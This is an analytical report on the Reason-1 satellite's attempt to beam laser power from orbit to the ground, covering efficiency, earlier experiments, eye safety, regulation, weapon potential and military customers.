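In laboratory tests by Sfasciamuro and colleagues, the best cells for 1,064-nanometre light converted between 14.6 and 16.3 per cent of it into electricity. They still used 40 per cent to calculate the efficiency of their whole system, and reported that 3.8 to 4.3 per cent of the sunlight falling on the satellite would become electricity on the Moon. With the efficiencies they measured, the figure would be less than 2 per cent.

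Reason-1's receiver would also be dimly lit. The satellite's beam would deliver around 13 watts per square metre, whereas Landis's cells would work under about 1,500, which is more than full sunlight. As light gets dimmer, a solar cell's voltage falls, and a larger share of the current it generates is lost to small leakages that hardly matter in bright light. The company could use mirrors or lenses to concentrate the beam onto fewer cells, but the mirrors or lenses would have to follow the satellite across the sky.

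Daylight would make the result hard to measure, because the Sun would put about 80 times as much light on the receiver as the laser would. Filtering out all but the laser's wavelength or switching the laser on and off in a known pattern would help, but the simplest solution is to test at night.

The end-to-end efficiency in the table is the product of the efficiencies of each step. It starts from the electricity at the satellite and leaves out losses in the solar panels, as is usual for power beaming.

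| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging the battery | 95% | 95% | Landis |
| Laser | 36% | 50% | Sfasciamuro and colleagues; Landis |
| Telescope and mirrors | 90% | 95% | Assumption |
| Clear air | 75% | 90% | Estimate from losses of sunlight |
| Share of light that lands on cells | 43% | 76% | Landis |
| Receiver cells | 15% | 50% | Sfasciamuro and colleagues; Landis |
| End to end | 1.5% | 15% | Product of the steps |

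The share of light that lands on cells allows for light that misses the receiver and light that falls in the gaps between cells. For the low figure, Landis assumed that half the beam would miss and that cells would cover 85 per cent of the surface. The high figure is based on a receiver that catches the whole bright disc, with cells covering 90 per cent of that area.

Every step would have to go well to reach 15 per cent. A middling value for each step gives about 7 per cent. That agrees with *Minimizing Losses in a Space Laser Power Beaming System* (Bellows, 2010), a US Air Force thesis about sending power from the International Space Station to a small satellite, which estimated less than 10 per cent even with no air in the way. With solar panels that are about 30 per cent efficient, about 0.5 to 5 per cent of the sunlight that Reason-1 collects for the beam would become electricity on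 the ground.

With mid-range values, about a fifth of the laser's light becomes electricity. A one-kilowatt laser would then deliver nearly 200 watts while the beam is on, or about three watt-hours in a minute, compared with the roughly 15 watt-hours a phone battery holds. That would be enough to show that the link works, but so little that outsiders would need the company's published measurements to judge how well.

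### Why not use microwaves?

Most earlier plans for space-based solar power used microwaves, which work in almost any weather. In laboratory tests, receiving antennas have turned more than 80 per cent of the microwave power reaching them into electricity. A laser link is unlikely to match microwaves in either bad-weather performance or receiver efficiency.

Diffraction makes microwaves hard to focus. A typical wavelength for power beaming is about five centimetres, nearly 50,000 times that of the laser in the example. According to the formula, an antenna one metre wide at 600 km would produce a spot 76 km across. Reducing the spot to 10 metres would require an antenna more than seven kilometres wide.

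Designers have therefore usually proposed enormous satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where they would stay above the same point on the equator and be in sunlight nearly all the time. Undecided describes a satellite kilometres wide, assembled from parts carried on hundreds of rocket flights, and a receiving station about a kilometre across. Such a station could supply a city around the clock in any weather, which a laser system on the scale of Reason-1 could not.

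Bhatt objects that nobody can build such a system in stages. "It's all or nothing," he told SpaceNews in 2024. A laser works on a small satellite, so the company can launch one satellite, learn from it and build a better one. A receiver 5 to 10 metres wide could also fit on a remote military base that has no room for a field of antennas.

This is a good argument for starting with a laser, but a weaker one for using lasers in the eventual system. Small satellites in low orbit have to take turns over each customer, carry batteries to work at night, and wait for clouds to clear. Microwaves are hard to test at small scale. Lasers are easier to test, but even a large laser system would still depend on the weather.

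### What a useful service would need

A remote base might need a steady 10 kilowatts, about as much as eight average American homes use. If a fifth of the light becomes electricity, the laser has to emit 50 kilowatts, some 50 times as much as Reason-1's, and draw about 130 kilowatts of electricity. With the best values in the table, it could emit about 31 kilowatts and draw 62. The receiver could stay the same size. A 50-kilowatt beam spread over a 10-metre circle is about two-thirds as bright as full sunlight. That brightness would suit the cells better but make safety a more serious concern.

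The satellite would have to be much larger. A laser that draws 130 kilowatts and emits 50 produces 80 kilowatts of heat. If its radiators shed as much heat per square metre as those in Landis's lunar station, it would need about 230 square metres of them to run continuously, nearly the area of a tennis court. It would also need more than 300 square metres of solar panels, unless it beamed for only part of each orbit and charged a large battery in between.

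Batteries only help if the solar panels can recharge them in time. Sfasciamuro and colleagues calculated that a lunar satellite would need a laser of at least 30 kilowatts to deliver five kilowatt-hours in a 20-minute pass. By their figures, the 600 kg satellite's 21 square metres of panels would supply about 3.5 kilowatts. Each pass would use about 28 kilowatt-hours, which the panels would take eight hours, or nearly three orbits, to replace.

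The telescope is less of a problem. One about half a metre wide could keep a good beam within five metres at a distance of 1,000 km. Spacecraft have carried much larger mirrors. The mirror on NASA's Kepler space telescope, which Landis used as a model, is 1.45 metres wide and weighs 86 kg.

The number of satellites needed depends on how low in the sky they can work. A satellite at a height of 550 km is about 1,000 km away when it is 30 degrees above the horizon. If that were the lowest working angle and satellites were spread evenly around the globe, about one in 260 would be in range of any given place. Cowboy Space originally planned 100 satellites, so a customer would have one in range at most 40 per cent of the time and would have to store energy for the rest. Orbits that kept the satellites over customers' latitudes for longer would raise that share. A service without gaps would probably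 need several hundred satellites.

Higher orbits would reduce that number. At 1,200 km, about one satellite in 75 would be in range, and each would stay in view for longer. But the distance would double, so the telescope would have to be a metre wide to keep the spot the same size, and the aim would have to be twice as precise. Radiation is also stronger at that height.

A fleet this size could serve customers all over the world, since each satellite passes over many of them in a day, but no number of satellites could supply a base under cloud. The base would need to keep the diesel generator that the satellites were meant to replace, have enough batteries to last until the sky cleared, or run a power line from a receiver somewhere sunnier.

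## What has Reason-1 shown so far, and what would be new?

Reason-1 has survived its launch and stayed in contact with its operators. By early December 2026, nine weeks into the mission, news outlets had reported no attempt to send power to the ground. If the receiver produces a useful amount of electricity, Reason-1 will apparently be the first satellite to deliver power to Earth by any method. A satellite experiment from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) sent microwaves to the ground in 2023, but the signal was far too weak to use as a source of power.

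### The first nine weeks

The satellite reached orbit on 1 October with the rest of Transporter-18's payloads. On 8 October Bhatt said the team was in daily contact with it. It must therefore have separated from the rocket, switched on and collected enough sunlight to keep running, but the contact doesn't show whether the laser works.

The next update came on 26 October, when the company unveiled its rocket. Joseph Yaffe, Cowboy Space's chief operating officer, told Woodburn that testing had turned up "zero red flags" and that the first beaming attempt was likely in the next few weeks. Woodburn's article doesn't list the tests. Engineers would normally check the batteries, temperatures and pointing before firing a laser this powerful, but we can't tell from Yaffe's comment whether the satellite checks were nearly complete or had barely started on the laser.

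"The next few weeks" were more or less over by early December. Bad weather alone probably doesn't explain the wait. A satellite in this kind of orbit passes nearly overhead about four times a week, roughly half of them at night, so the team should have had about ten good passes at night since Yaffe spoke. Some of those would have had clear skies unless the receiver is in a very cloudy place. The team may have found something to fix, or it may have tried and not yet announced the outcome, since companies often take a few weeks to publish even a good result.

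Nine weeks is not long by the standards of earlier missions. Caltech's experiment launched on 3 January 2023, ran its first test in orbit two months later and first tried to send a beam to the ground after 20 weeks. The US Naval Research Laboratory had a laser experiment working on the International Space Station about a week after launch, but the station supplied the power and the beam never left the equipment. If Cowboy Space still has nothing to report by the spring, a serious problem will look more likely.

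### Reaching the ground from orbit

Caltech's MAPLE experiment flew at about 527 km, close to the height Cowboy Space planned for Reason-1. *Wireless Power Transfer in Space using Flexible, Lightweight, Coherent Arrays* (Ayling, Fikes and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of test. In one, 32 small antennas sent microwaves to a receiver inside the same shoebox-sized payload. The receiver produced up to 251 milliwatts, enough to light an LED. The amplifiers behind the antennas drew about 6.4 watts, so the receiver recovered about 4 per cent of that power as electricity.

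For the other, the researchers aimed the beam out of a window in the payload at a dish 67 cm wide on a laboratory roof in Pasadena. They detected the beam on all three passes they tried between May and July 2023. Caltech announced the first detection, which was made on 22 May local time. The signal appeared when the satellite rose above the horizon, and its frequency shifted as expected for a source moving at the satellite's speed, which left little doubt that the satellite was the source.

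The researchers had predicted a signal of about ten billionths of a billionth of a watt, even with perfect aim, and the spacecraft carrying MAPLE never managed to keep the bright part of the beam on the dish. Ayling and colleagues don't claim to have delivered power to the ground. They use "power transfer" only when a receiver collects more power than it needs to operate, and call anything less "detection".

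MAPLE also had trouble with heat. During its first run in orbit, the output rose to about 250 milliwatts, then fell to 175 before the run ended. The researchers concluded that the chips were overheating, probably because the epoxy meant to carry their heat away had bonded poorly. The chips' performance recovered whenever they cooled down. The whole array used only a few watts, whereas Reason-1's laser would probably produce more than a kilowatt of heat while on.

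### Sending useful power through air

Experiments on the ground have delivered far more power over much shorter distances. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (2025), announced in May 2025 that a team in New Mexico had delivered more than 800 watts over 8.6 km for 30 seconds. The previous best result with a published power figure was 230 watts over 1.7 km.

DARPA's beam travelled only a small fraction of the several hundred kilometres from orbit to the ground, but it crossed about as much air as a beam from a satellite directly overhead. If the whole atmosphere were as dense as it is at the ground, it would be only about 8 km deep. DARPA's beam ran level through low-lying air, where dust and turbulence are worst. Getting a beam through clear air is therefore one of the less worrying parts of Reason-1's task.

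The receiver is harder to compare. DARPA's has a small opening that lets the beam in and very little light back out. A curved mirror inside spreads the light over dozens of solar cells. This design suits a narrow, intense beam, but Reason-1's beam would be metres wide and about 1 per cent as bright as sunlight when it arrived. To use a receiver like DARPA's, Cowboy Space would first have to gather the light with a mirror or lens several metres across.

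At shorter distances, DARPA's team turned more than 20 per cent of the laser's light into electricity. Even at 20 per cent, producing 800 watts would take a four-kilowatt laser, about four times as powerful as the one on Reason-1. The team built the receiver in about three months and was not aiming for high efficiency, so a better design could probably convert more of the light.

In October 2025, Star Catcher, whose Protostar satellite shared Reason-1's rocket, delivered more power by laser than DARPA had. Its lasers generated more than 1.1 kilowatts of electricity from ordinary solar panels at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, according to the company's *Record-Breaking Optical Power Beaming Proves Path to Scalable Power Grid for Space* (2025). Bloomberg's *Space Startup Beams More Laser Energy to Panels Than Ever Before* reports that the panels were more than a kilometre from the lasers. That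 is about an eighth of DARPA's distance, so DARPA still holds the distance record for beaming hundreds of watts.

Star Catcher's test is useful evidence that a beam can run real equipment. The panels included a type already used on satellites, and the beam recharged the batteries of a prototype lunar rover. But the light on the panels was one to ten times as strong as sunlight, which is at least a hundred times as strong as what Reason-1 is likely to deliver. Star Catcher did not publish an efficiency figure.

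### Beaming from a moving source

In both of those tests, the laser and the receiver were on the ground. Overview Energy put its laser on an aircraft, which makes its test the closest precedent for Reason-1. The start-up announced in December 2025 that it had sent power by near-infrared laser from a height of 5,000 metres to a receiver that converted it to electricity. Its founder, Marc Berte, told SpaceNews (republished by ISS Tracker) that the test used the same tracking and guidance methods the company would use in space.

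An aircraft is a better stand-in for a satellite than its speed suggests, because what matters for tracking is how fast the pointing system has to turn to stay on the receiver. An aircraft flying at about 250 km an hour at an altitude of 5 km needs the same turning rate as a satellite passing overhead at an altitude of 550 km. However, the satellite has to aim about 110 times as precisely to hit a target of the same size, and the aircraft is a bumpier platform.

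It is unclear how much power reached Overview's receiver. Berte said the aircraft transmitted "multiple thousands of watts". The magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *Researchers Beam Power From a Moving Airplane*, said the test transferred "only a sprinkling of power". Both could be true if most of the light missed the solar cells or the cells were poorly matched to it. Cowboy Space could create the same confusion if it announces its laser's power but not its receiver's output.

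Overview Energy lists power from low Earth orbit as its next step and has booked a launch for early 2028. Cowboy Space therefore has more than a year's lead, even if its first attempts fail. Cowboy Space's next satellite, Reason-2, is due in 2027, but its announced purpose is to run AI chips.

Ahmad's profile doesn't give the distance, power or efficiency of Cowboy Space's ground tests, so outsiders have no figure to compare with a result from orbit.

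### Running for months in space

SWELL, the Naval Research Laboratory's small experiment on the space station, stood out for how long it ran. Hamisevicz (2023), in *First In-Space Laser Power Beaming Experiment Surpasses 100 Days*, reports that it supplied about 1.5 watts almost continuously. Over 100 days, that is about 3.6 kilowatt-hours, more than the 2.8 kilowatt-hours Star Catcher reported for its whole campaign and about 13 times DARPA's total. A minute of beaming from Reason-1 might yield three watt-hours, so the satellite would need about 1,200 successful passes to match SWELL.

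SWELL's efficiency of about 11 per cent was more than ten times the team's goal. Reason-1 has the much harder task of sending power from orbit to the ground, so a higher efficiency would be surprisingly good.

| Test | Date | Distance | Power at the receiver | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech, inside the payload | March 2023 | Less than a metre | 0.25 W | About 4%, from the amplifiers' power |
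| Caltech, orbit to ground | May to July 2023 | At least 527 km | About 0.00000000000000001 W predicted | Not meaningful |
| Naval Research Laboratory | From March 2023 | 1.45 m | About 1.5 W | About 11%, end to end |
| DARPA | Announced May 2025 | 8.6 km | Over 800 W | Over 20%, from laser light, at shorter distances |
| Star Catcher | October 2025 | Over 1 km | Over 1,100 W | Not published |
| Overview Energy | Announced December 2025 | At least 5 km | Not published | Not published |
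| Cowboy Space, on the ground | By January 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Reason-1 | No attempt reported by early December 2026 | About 550 km or more, if it flies as planned | Perhaps 200 W with a large receiver | Estimated 1.5 to 15%, end to end |

### What would count as success?

Cowboy Space could announce a success if a sensor at the ground station merely detected the laser's light. That wouldn't be new, because satellites such as NFIRE have already sent data to the ground by laser.

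Detecting the beam would also be poor evidence that the company could run a power service, because light sensors are so sensitive. If Reason-1's beam arrived a kilometre wide instead of 10 metres, it would be 10,000 times weaker, with little more than a milliwatt falling on each square metre. A sensor the size of a fingernail could still detect it easily at night, but a 10-metre-wide receiver that might produce 400 watts from a well-focused beam would produce less than a twentieth of a watt. The team may even widen the beam on purpose in early tests, as in Landis's method for finding the receiver. A detection would show that the laser works in orbit and points in roughly the right direction, which is a necessary step, but most of the difficult work would remain.

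Electricity from the receiver would be new, provided there is enough of it. Even a light sensor produces a tiny current, so "electricity measured" needs a minimum. Ayling and colleagues use a sensible definition, which is that the receiver should produce more than it consumes. A one-square-metre panel that gives five watts might not power its own electronics and any beacon that guides the satellite, while a receiver that gives 200 watts probably would. Cowboy Space should therefore publish the receiver's size, its output in watts, and how long that output lasted.

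A result like that would support a stronger claim than the company made at launch, which was only for the first *laser* power beaming from orbit to Earth. Claims to be first need careful wording in this field. Ayling and colleagues describe MAPLE as the first documented wireless energy transfer in space, to the best of their knowledge. According to Hamisevicz, the Naval Research Laboratory says the same of LEctenna, an experiment it operated in orbit in 2020. Neither experiment delivered useful power to the ground, so that would still be a first.

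The efficiency would be a better guide to whether the technology is worth developing. To calculate it, engineers need to measure the electricity going into the laser and the electricity coming out of the receiver during the same pass. A company can report a higher figure by starting the calculation later in the chain. DARPA's 20 per cent, for example, starts from the laser's light. With a laser that turns 38 per cent of its electricity into light, the same link would have an end-to-end efficiency of about 8 per cent. Counting only the light that lands on the solar cells would raise the figure even more, because it would leave out the light that missed them. A measured end-to-end efficiency from orbit to ground would be another first, even if it were only 1 or 2 per cent.

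Repeated passes would show whether the first success was partly luck. A single successful pass needs clear air, a working laser and accurate pointing for less than a minute. Results from ten scheduled attempts, including failures and their causes, would show how often those conditions occur together. Caltech has already detected its beam on three passes out of three, so repetition would be new only if Reason-1 delivered usable electricity each time.

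Longer runs can also reveal faults that short ones miss. In some of MAPLE's tests, the current drawn by one overheating chip dropped after about 20 seconds, but the other chip took about 100 seconds to show the same fault, so a 30-second test would have missed it. Over months, heat and radiation may weaken Reason-1's laser or its optics. MAPLE's output fell by about 15 per cent between benchmark tests about eight months apart.

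Outside verification would make any of these results more convincing. Caltech's researchers set a good example by publishing their measurements with a long account of what went wrong. A team from the Naval Research Laboratory measured DARPA's record, according to Crabtree (2025), in *Naval Research Laboratory Scientists Recognized by DARPA*. The laboratory was a partner in the project, so it was not fully independent, but a separate company had designed the receiver. Star Catcher's figures come from the company itself, although several customers ran their own equipment on its beam.

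Cowboy Space could invite a similar team to measure the receiver's output during a pass with the team's own calibrated instruments. The Naval Research Laboratory would be an obvious choice because it has the experience, and the Defense Department fund that backed Cowboy Space's project also sponsored SWELL.

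## Is a power laser pointed at Earth safe, and who regulates it?

At the power and width Cowboy Space has described, Reason-1's beam would probably not injure someone who looked up at it with the naked eye. It could injure someone looking through binoculars, and a commercial service would need a brighter beam that could injure even the naked eye. The US government licenses a satellite's radio, but no agency is clearly responsible for approving its laser.

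### What the beam could do to an eye

The illustrative 13 watts per square metre on the ground is too weak to warm the skin noticeably. Eyes are more vulnerable because they focus light. The satellite is so far away that its laser light arrives as if from a single point, so the eye focuses it into a tiny spot on the retina.

How much light reaches the retina depends on the wavelength. European Union law classes infrared light between 780 and 1,400 nanometres as IRA. This light passes through the front of the eye much as visible light does, but people can't see it, so they don't blink or look away. At longer wavelengths, water in the front of the eye absorbs most of the light first.

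The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP, 2013) publishes the international exposure limits. Scientists expect no harm to the eyes or skin below these limits, according to the UK government's *Ubiquitous Lasers*. For a point-like source and an exposure of ten seconds or more, the limit is 10 watts per square metre multiplied by a factor that depends on the wavelength. At 1,064 nanometres the factor is 5, so the limit is 50 watts per square metre. Reason-1's 13 watts per square metre is about a quarter of that.

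The real margin may be much smaller, because 13 watts per square metre is an average over the whole spot. The diffraction formula describes a beam whose centre is 3.7 times as bright as the average, or about 47 watts per square metre before losses in the air. Cowboy Space hasn't disclosed the wavelength either, and at 800 nanometres the limit would be only 16 watts per square metre.

| Beam | Viewer | Effective irradiance at the eye (W/m²) | Compared with the limit at 1,064 nm |
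|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW over 10 m, average | Naked eye | 13 | A quarter |
| 1 kW over 10 m, centre | Naked eye | 47 | Just under |
| 1 kW over 5 m, average | Naked eye | 51 | About equal |
| 1 kW over 10 m, average | 50 mm binoculars | 650 | 13 times |
| 1 kW over 10 m, average | 20 cm telescope | 10,000 | 200 times |
| 50 kW over 10 m, average | Naked eye | 640 | 13 times |

Binoculars with lenses 50 mm wide collect about 50 times as much light as a pupil opened to 7 mm in the dark. In a beam of 13 watts per square metre, the light collected by a lens only 14 mm wide could reach the limit for the eye. The viewer would have to stand in the beam and look at the satellite. This is unlikely to happen by chance, but some amateur astronomers follow satellites through binoculars.

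Reflections could carry the light beyond the ground station. A flat window reflects less than a tenth of the light that hits it nearly straight on, so the reflection would be harmless to the naked eye. Viewed through 50 mm binoculars, it could still roughly reach the safety limit. A curved, polished surface could concentrate the light, while a rough one would scatter it harmlessly.

### A small receiver or a safe beam

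Halving a beam's width makes it four times as intense. Bhatt told Payload that lasers would allow receivers 5 to 10 metres wide. At 5 metres, the average intensity of a one-kilowatt beam would already be about the exposure limit.

The conflict is much greater for a paying customer. The 50-kilowatt laser needed to supply a remote base would average 13 times the limit over a 10-metre circle. To bring even the centre of the beam down to the limit, the company would have to widen the spot to about 68 metres across, which would cover half the area of a football pitch. A receiver that size would no longer be compact, which is the laser's main advantage over microwaves.

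Overview Energy plans to use solar farms as large receivers for near-infrared light sent from geostationary orbit. It says the light is safe for people, animals, aircraft and spacecraft. That is plausible if the beam is wide enough, but the claim needs an irradiance figure to support it.

A longer wavelength would also help, because ICNIRP's limit for long exposures rises to 1,000 watts per square metre beyond 1,400 nanometres. But the lasers and solar cells available for those wavelengths are generally less efficient, so the satellite would need more power and cooling. The remaining option is to keep the bright, narrow beam and keep people out of it.

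### Keeping people out of the beam

The main safeguard Cowboy Space has described publicly is that its satellites should lock only onto verified ground stations. Bhatt said in 2024 that the small team already included two laser safety officers. The company hasn't explained how a satellite verifies a station, how quickly the laser switches off if it loses the lock, or how large an area staff keep clear around the receiver. It hasn't published any independent test of these measures.

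At this power, a frozen steering mirror is one of the safer failures. The spot would move across the ground at more than seven kilometres a second and pass over a person in little more than a thousandth of a second. The exposure would be about a fortieth of ICNIRP's limit for such a short flash, though with a 50-kilowatt laser it would be slightly over the limit.

A beam that steadily follows the wrong place is more dangerous. From 550 km, a pointing error as large as that of Apex's precision satellite body would put the spot about 210 metres from the receiver, outside any fence, and it could stay there for a minute. A sensor at the receiver should detect the missing light, so a sensible design would switch the laser off unless the station kept confirming that the beam was arriving.

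In a 2019 ground test, the US Naval Research Laboratory sent 400 watts across 325 metres in a beam that shut off automatically when something approached it. This could work from orbit too. A radio warning would take about two thousandths of a second to reach a satellite at 550 km, and light already on its way would keep arriving for about as long again. An airliner moves only about a metre in those four thousandths of a second. Detecting every aircraft, bird or person early enough is more difficult.

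### Aircraft, satellites and telescopes

An airliner would cross a 10-metre beam in about 0.04 seconds. At Reason-1's power, that is too short to harm a pilot's unaided eyes. The light is also invisible, so it wouldn't dazzle the pilot as a green laser pointer does. A 50-kilowatt beam would exceed the eye exposure limit even in that time.

Operators can automatically keep the beam away from many aircraft. *Autonomous aircraft surveillance for controlling laser beam transmission into the sky* (Rush and Lautenbach, 2024) describes a system that decodes the position messages aircraft broadcast and calculates how far each one is from the beam. Some gliders and light aircraft don't broadcast their position, so a commercial station would probably need radar or cameras as well.

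The beam is much narrower and brighter close to the satellite. At around the height of the International Space Station, 150 km below Reason-1, a beam from a 10 cm telescope would be less than four metres wide and would average about 84 watts per square metre. Another spacecraft would normally cross it within a few thousandths of a second. The most likely damage is to sensitive instruments that point upwards, such as the cameras satellites use to navigate by the stars.

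Most observatories would never detect an infrared beam a few metres wide. But if a telescope with an eight-metre mirror were inside the beam and pointing at the satellite, it would collect more than 600 watts and focus that power on its instruments. Keeping receivers well away from observatories would largely solve the problem.

### Who has authority in the United States?

The FCC licenses the satellite's radio links. The Communications Act gives it authority over the "transmission of energy or communications or signals by radio", which would include a microwave power beam. But the FCC's rules define radio waves as having frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz, so a 1,064-nanometre laser, at about 282,000 gigahertz, falls outside the definition. New Space Economy's *FCC Regulation of Satellite Laser Communications* (2026) likewise concludes that the agency's involvement usually depends on the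 satellite system, not the laser's wavelength.

Companies sometimes tell the FCC about laser safety anyway. In a 2017 filing, Analytical Space included an eye-safety summary for Radix, a small satellite with a laser of up to half a watt at 1,550 nanometres.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates navigable airspace, and its circular on outdoor lasers explains how it reviews planned operations. FAA Form 7140-1 is for anyone planning to send an invisible beam through that airspace at more than the maximum permissible exposure. In the illustrative figures, Reason-1's beam would be just below that limit, while a commercial beam could be far above it.

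Submitting the form is mostly voluntary. The FAA wrote in a filing that even operators who need special permission for their laser "voluntarily disclose" their plans. Federal law requires FAA clearance for only a few kinds of outdoor laser, such as those in light shows. The FAA also reviews payloads before commercial launches and can block one that would endanger public safety or national security. That review was probably the government's best chance to examine Reason-1's laser before it flew, but Cowboy Space hasn't said whether the FAA examined it.

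The military runs a Laser Clearinghouse to protect satellites. According to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Laser tagged*, an operator submits the laser's location, the times it will fire and where it will point, and the clearinghouse sends back the periods when the laser can fire without hitting a satellite.

These rules don't bind private operators. The Department of Defense's *Management of Laser Illumination of Objects in Space* (2016) applies to lasers the department owns or operates, including those in space. Other operators can ask for the same help, which the military provides "as resources allow". The department could make clearance a condition of its funding for Cowboy Space, but neither has said it did. The instruction also exempts lasers not directed above the horizon. This exemption makes sense for a laser on the ground, but it is unclear how it applies to one pointing down from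 orbit.

### The mirror that the FCC declined to regulate

The FCC's recent decision on Reflect Orbital, a California start-up that wants to sell reflected sunlight at night, shows how the agency treats light from a satellite. The company's test satellite, Earendil-1, is to carry a mirror 18 metres on each side and light a patch of ground about five kilometres wide, according to SatNews. The proposal drew nearly 1,900 comments, most of them opposed.

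The FCC's Space Bureau approved the satellite on 9 July 2026. In the *Order and Authorization* (2026), the bureau reviewed the radio links and the risk of orbital debris, including debris from the mirror. It ruled that the mirror's other effects, including harm to astronomy, wildlife and the eyes of people using telescopes, were outside its authority, even though the company would steer the mirror by radio.

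The bureau added that it would have approved the satellite even if it had authority over the light. It was a single satellite on a short mission, and Reflect Orbital said a viewer would be at risk only when looking through a telescope with a lens more than 12 inches (30 cm) wide. The bureau dismissed worries about pilots as hypothetical because they assumed tens of thousands of mirrors, and called claims about use as a weapon speculative.

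The ruling on authority would also apply to a power laser, which isn't radio either, but the reassurance about safety wouldn't. Reflect Orbital's mirror would put roughly 0.02 watts per square metre on the ground, so Reason-1's beam would be more than 500 times as bright, and it would be dangerous to look at through binoculars. However, a correctly aimed laser would light little more than its receiver, while the mirror would light an area the size of a town.

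Before the decision, *Who Owns the Night Sky* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal site, warned that approval without an independent environmental assessment would signal that a company could build 50,000 mirrors with no formal review of their effects on health or wildlife. The FCC answered that it would judge any later application on its merits. But if the agency has no authority over the light from one mirror, it probably has none over the light from 50,000. A court, Congress or the full Commission could still disagree.

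The order does require Reflect Orbital to keep the commitments it made to the FCC, including a promise to work with NASA and the National Science Foundation to protect astronomy. If Cowboy Space made promises about its laser in a licence application, the FCC might be able to control the laser indirectly by enforcing them.

### Reason-1's own licence

It is unclear whether Cowboy Space made any such promises. Some authorisation should cover the satellite's radio, but neither the company nor news coverage of the mission has identified it. The application could be under the company's old name, Aetherflux, or a partner's name. Ahmad wrote in January 2026 that the company was talking to the FAA and the FCC about its approach, but that doesn't show what either agency approved.

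The licence may contain nothing about the laser. The conditions in Reflect Orbital's licence deal mostly with radio frequencies, ground stations and deadlines. The application could be more informative, particularly if it gives the laser's wavelength, power and shut-off time. Cowboy Space could settle many of the safety questions by publishing those figures itself.

### Could a power laser be a weapon?

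Reason-1 could not burn anything on the ground because its beam is far less concentrated than a laser weapon's, which is focused on a small area. AeroVironment (2026), which makes laser weapons, says they focus the beam at a chosen distance and that its intensity falls about tenfold within a few hundred metres beyond that point. A 20-kilowatt beam focused on a spot 10 cm wide delivers about 2.5 million watts per square metre, some 200,000 times the irradiance of Reason-1's beam.

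Better aim or different software wouldn't close that gap. To focus its light onto a 10 cm spot from 550 km, Reason-1 would need a telescope about 14 metres wide, more than twice the width of the James Webb Space Telescope's mirror. Even then, one kilowatt would produce only about 130,000 watts per square metre. That would still be dangerous. Breakthrough Initiatives' *Launch*, a plan to push tiny probes towards the stars with a huge ground-based laser, treats 100,000 watts per square metre as hazardous to birds, aircraft and satellites.

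A commercial satellite with a half-metre telescope could narrow a 50-kilowatt laser beam to a spot about three metres wide and eight times as bright as full sunlight. That could blind people looking towards the laser and burn the skin of someone who stayed in the beam, though it would still be far weaker than a weapon designed to destroy things. Ten satellites aiming at the same place would be more worrying, but only one in 260 would be in range of any given place, so an evenly spread fleet would need about 2,600 satellites to have ten available.

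Other satellites would be easier targets, because there is no air in the way and they may be much closer. Ten kilometres from Reason-1, its beam would be about 25 cm wide and more than ten times as strong as sunlight in orbit. That might be enough to damage a camera or overheat a delicate part if the beam stayed on it.

At short range on the ground, the same laser equipment can both send power and counter drones. In June 2026 the US Naval Research Laboratory reported on a system that switches rapidly between the two, according to UAS Magazine's *Navy researchers demonstrate laser system that beams power and counter drones*. Other governments may therefore be reluctant to trust a power company's assurance that its lasers are harmless, especially when its first intended customers include military bases. They could calculate a satellite's narrowest possible beam from the width of its telescope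 and its laser's wavelength, power and beam quality, but Cowboy Space has not yet published those figures.

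## Who would buy power from orbit, and why did the company turn to computing?

The most likely first buyers of power from orbit are armed forces, which already spend heavily to get fuel to places with no grid. Even they would probably find power from small laser satellites very expensive. A satellite that runs computer chips on board can use roughly 13 times as much of its electricity as one that beams it to the ground. This difference largely explains why Cowboy Space turned to computing.

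### Customers without a grid

Reim reports that in April 2025 the company named two markets, the US Defense Department and disaster relief. *Space Energy Company Aetherflux Raises $50M Series A* (Bowden, 2025) mentions the Army and Navy in particular.

Disaster relief is a plausible use but a difficult market. Ten kilowatts could keep a clinic's refrigerators and a radio mast running after an earthquake. But a team would have to bring in the receiver first, and it could usually bring a generator instead. Storms also tend to leave cloud behind. Relief agencies need power rarely and at short notice, so they are unlikely to pay for a fleet of satellites on their own, though they could use one that the military had already paid for.

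The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, also wants to power drones. Reason-1's beam is too weak for that. It would give a one-square-metre panel about five watts, and even a small quadcopter needs a hundred or more to hover. A remote base would need a 50-kilowatt laser, which could give the same panel about 250 watts, but the drone would have to stay inside a 10-metre circle and would receive power only while a satellite was in range.

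### What a kilowatt-hour is worth at a remote base

A diesel generator produces about 12 kilowatt-hours from a gallon of fuel. At $4 a gallon, the fuel costs 33 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the price of power from a large solar farm. If trucks, helicopters and armed escorts raise the real cost of the fuel to $40 a gallon, each kilowatt-hour costs more than $3.

People also die delivering fuel. Congress began financing the Operational Energy Capability Improvement Fund, which later backed Cowboy Space, in 2012, "when supply lines were highly contested in Afghanistan", the fund said in a statement quoted by CleanTechnica (2025). The recent war with Iran renewed worries about supply lines by showing how easily an enemy can attack fuel supplies, according to Breaking Defense's *Why DoD, Silicon Valley now are betting on solar power beaming sats* (2026).

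But beamed power would replace only part of what convoys carry. A base that uses a steady 10 kilowatts burns about 20 gallons of fuel a day in its generator. Without that demand, convoys would be smaller or less frequent, but they would still have to bring fuel for vehicles and food, water and ammunition for troops.

The price also has to cover the satellites. Suppose a satellite with a 50-kilowatt laser delivers 10 kilowatts whenever it is beaming, and has a customer under a clear sky within range a quarter of the time. That is optimistic, because the satellite would spend most of its life over oceans. Over five years it would deliver about 110,000 kilowatt-hours. If it cost $10 million to build and launch, the power would cost about $90 per kilowatt-hour, the same as power from a generator burning diesel at $1,100 a gallon. At $1 million per satellite, the price would fall to $9, equivalent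 to diesel at about $110 a gallon, which a few very dangerous or isolated bases might pay. But that $1 million would have to cover hundreds of square metres of solar panels and radiators, as well as the laser and the launch.

Reason-1 itself is far from being a product. It might deliver three watt-hours in a minute under good conditions, which would be worth about a cent at $3 per kilowatt-hour.

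### What the Pentagon has paid for

The Pentagon is interested in beaming power to the ground, but most of the sums it has committed are small. Its energy fund backed Cowboy Space in February 2025 for a project called AETHER, according to the Space Frontier Foundation. In September 2026 a Pentagon energy investment programme chose another company, Katalyst Space, for a project to beam power from space to remote locations (Jewett, 2026, *Katalyst to Demo Space-Based Power Beaming for Pentagon Energy Investment Program*). It is unclear how much either company received.

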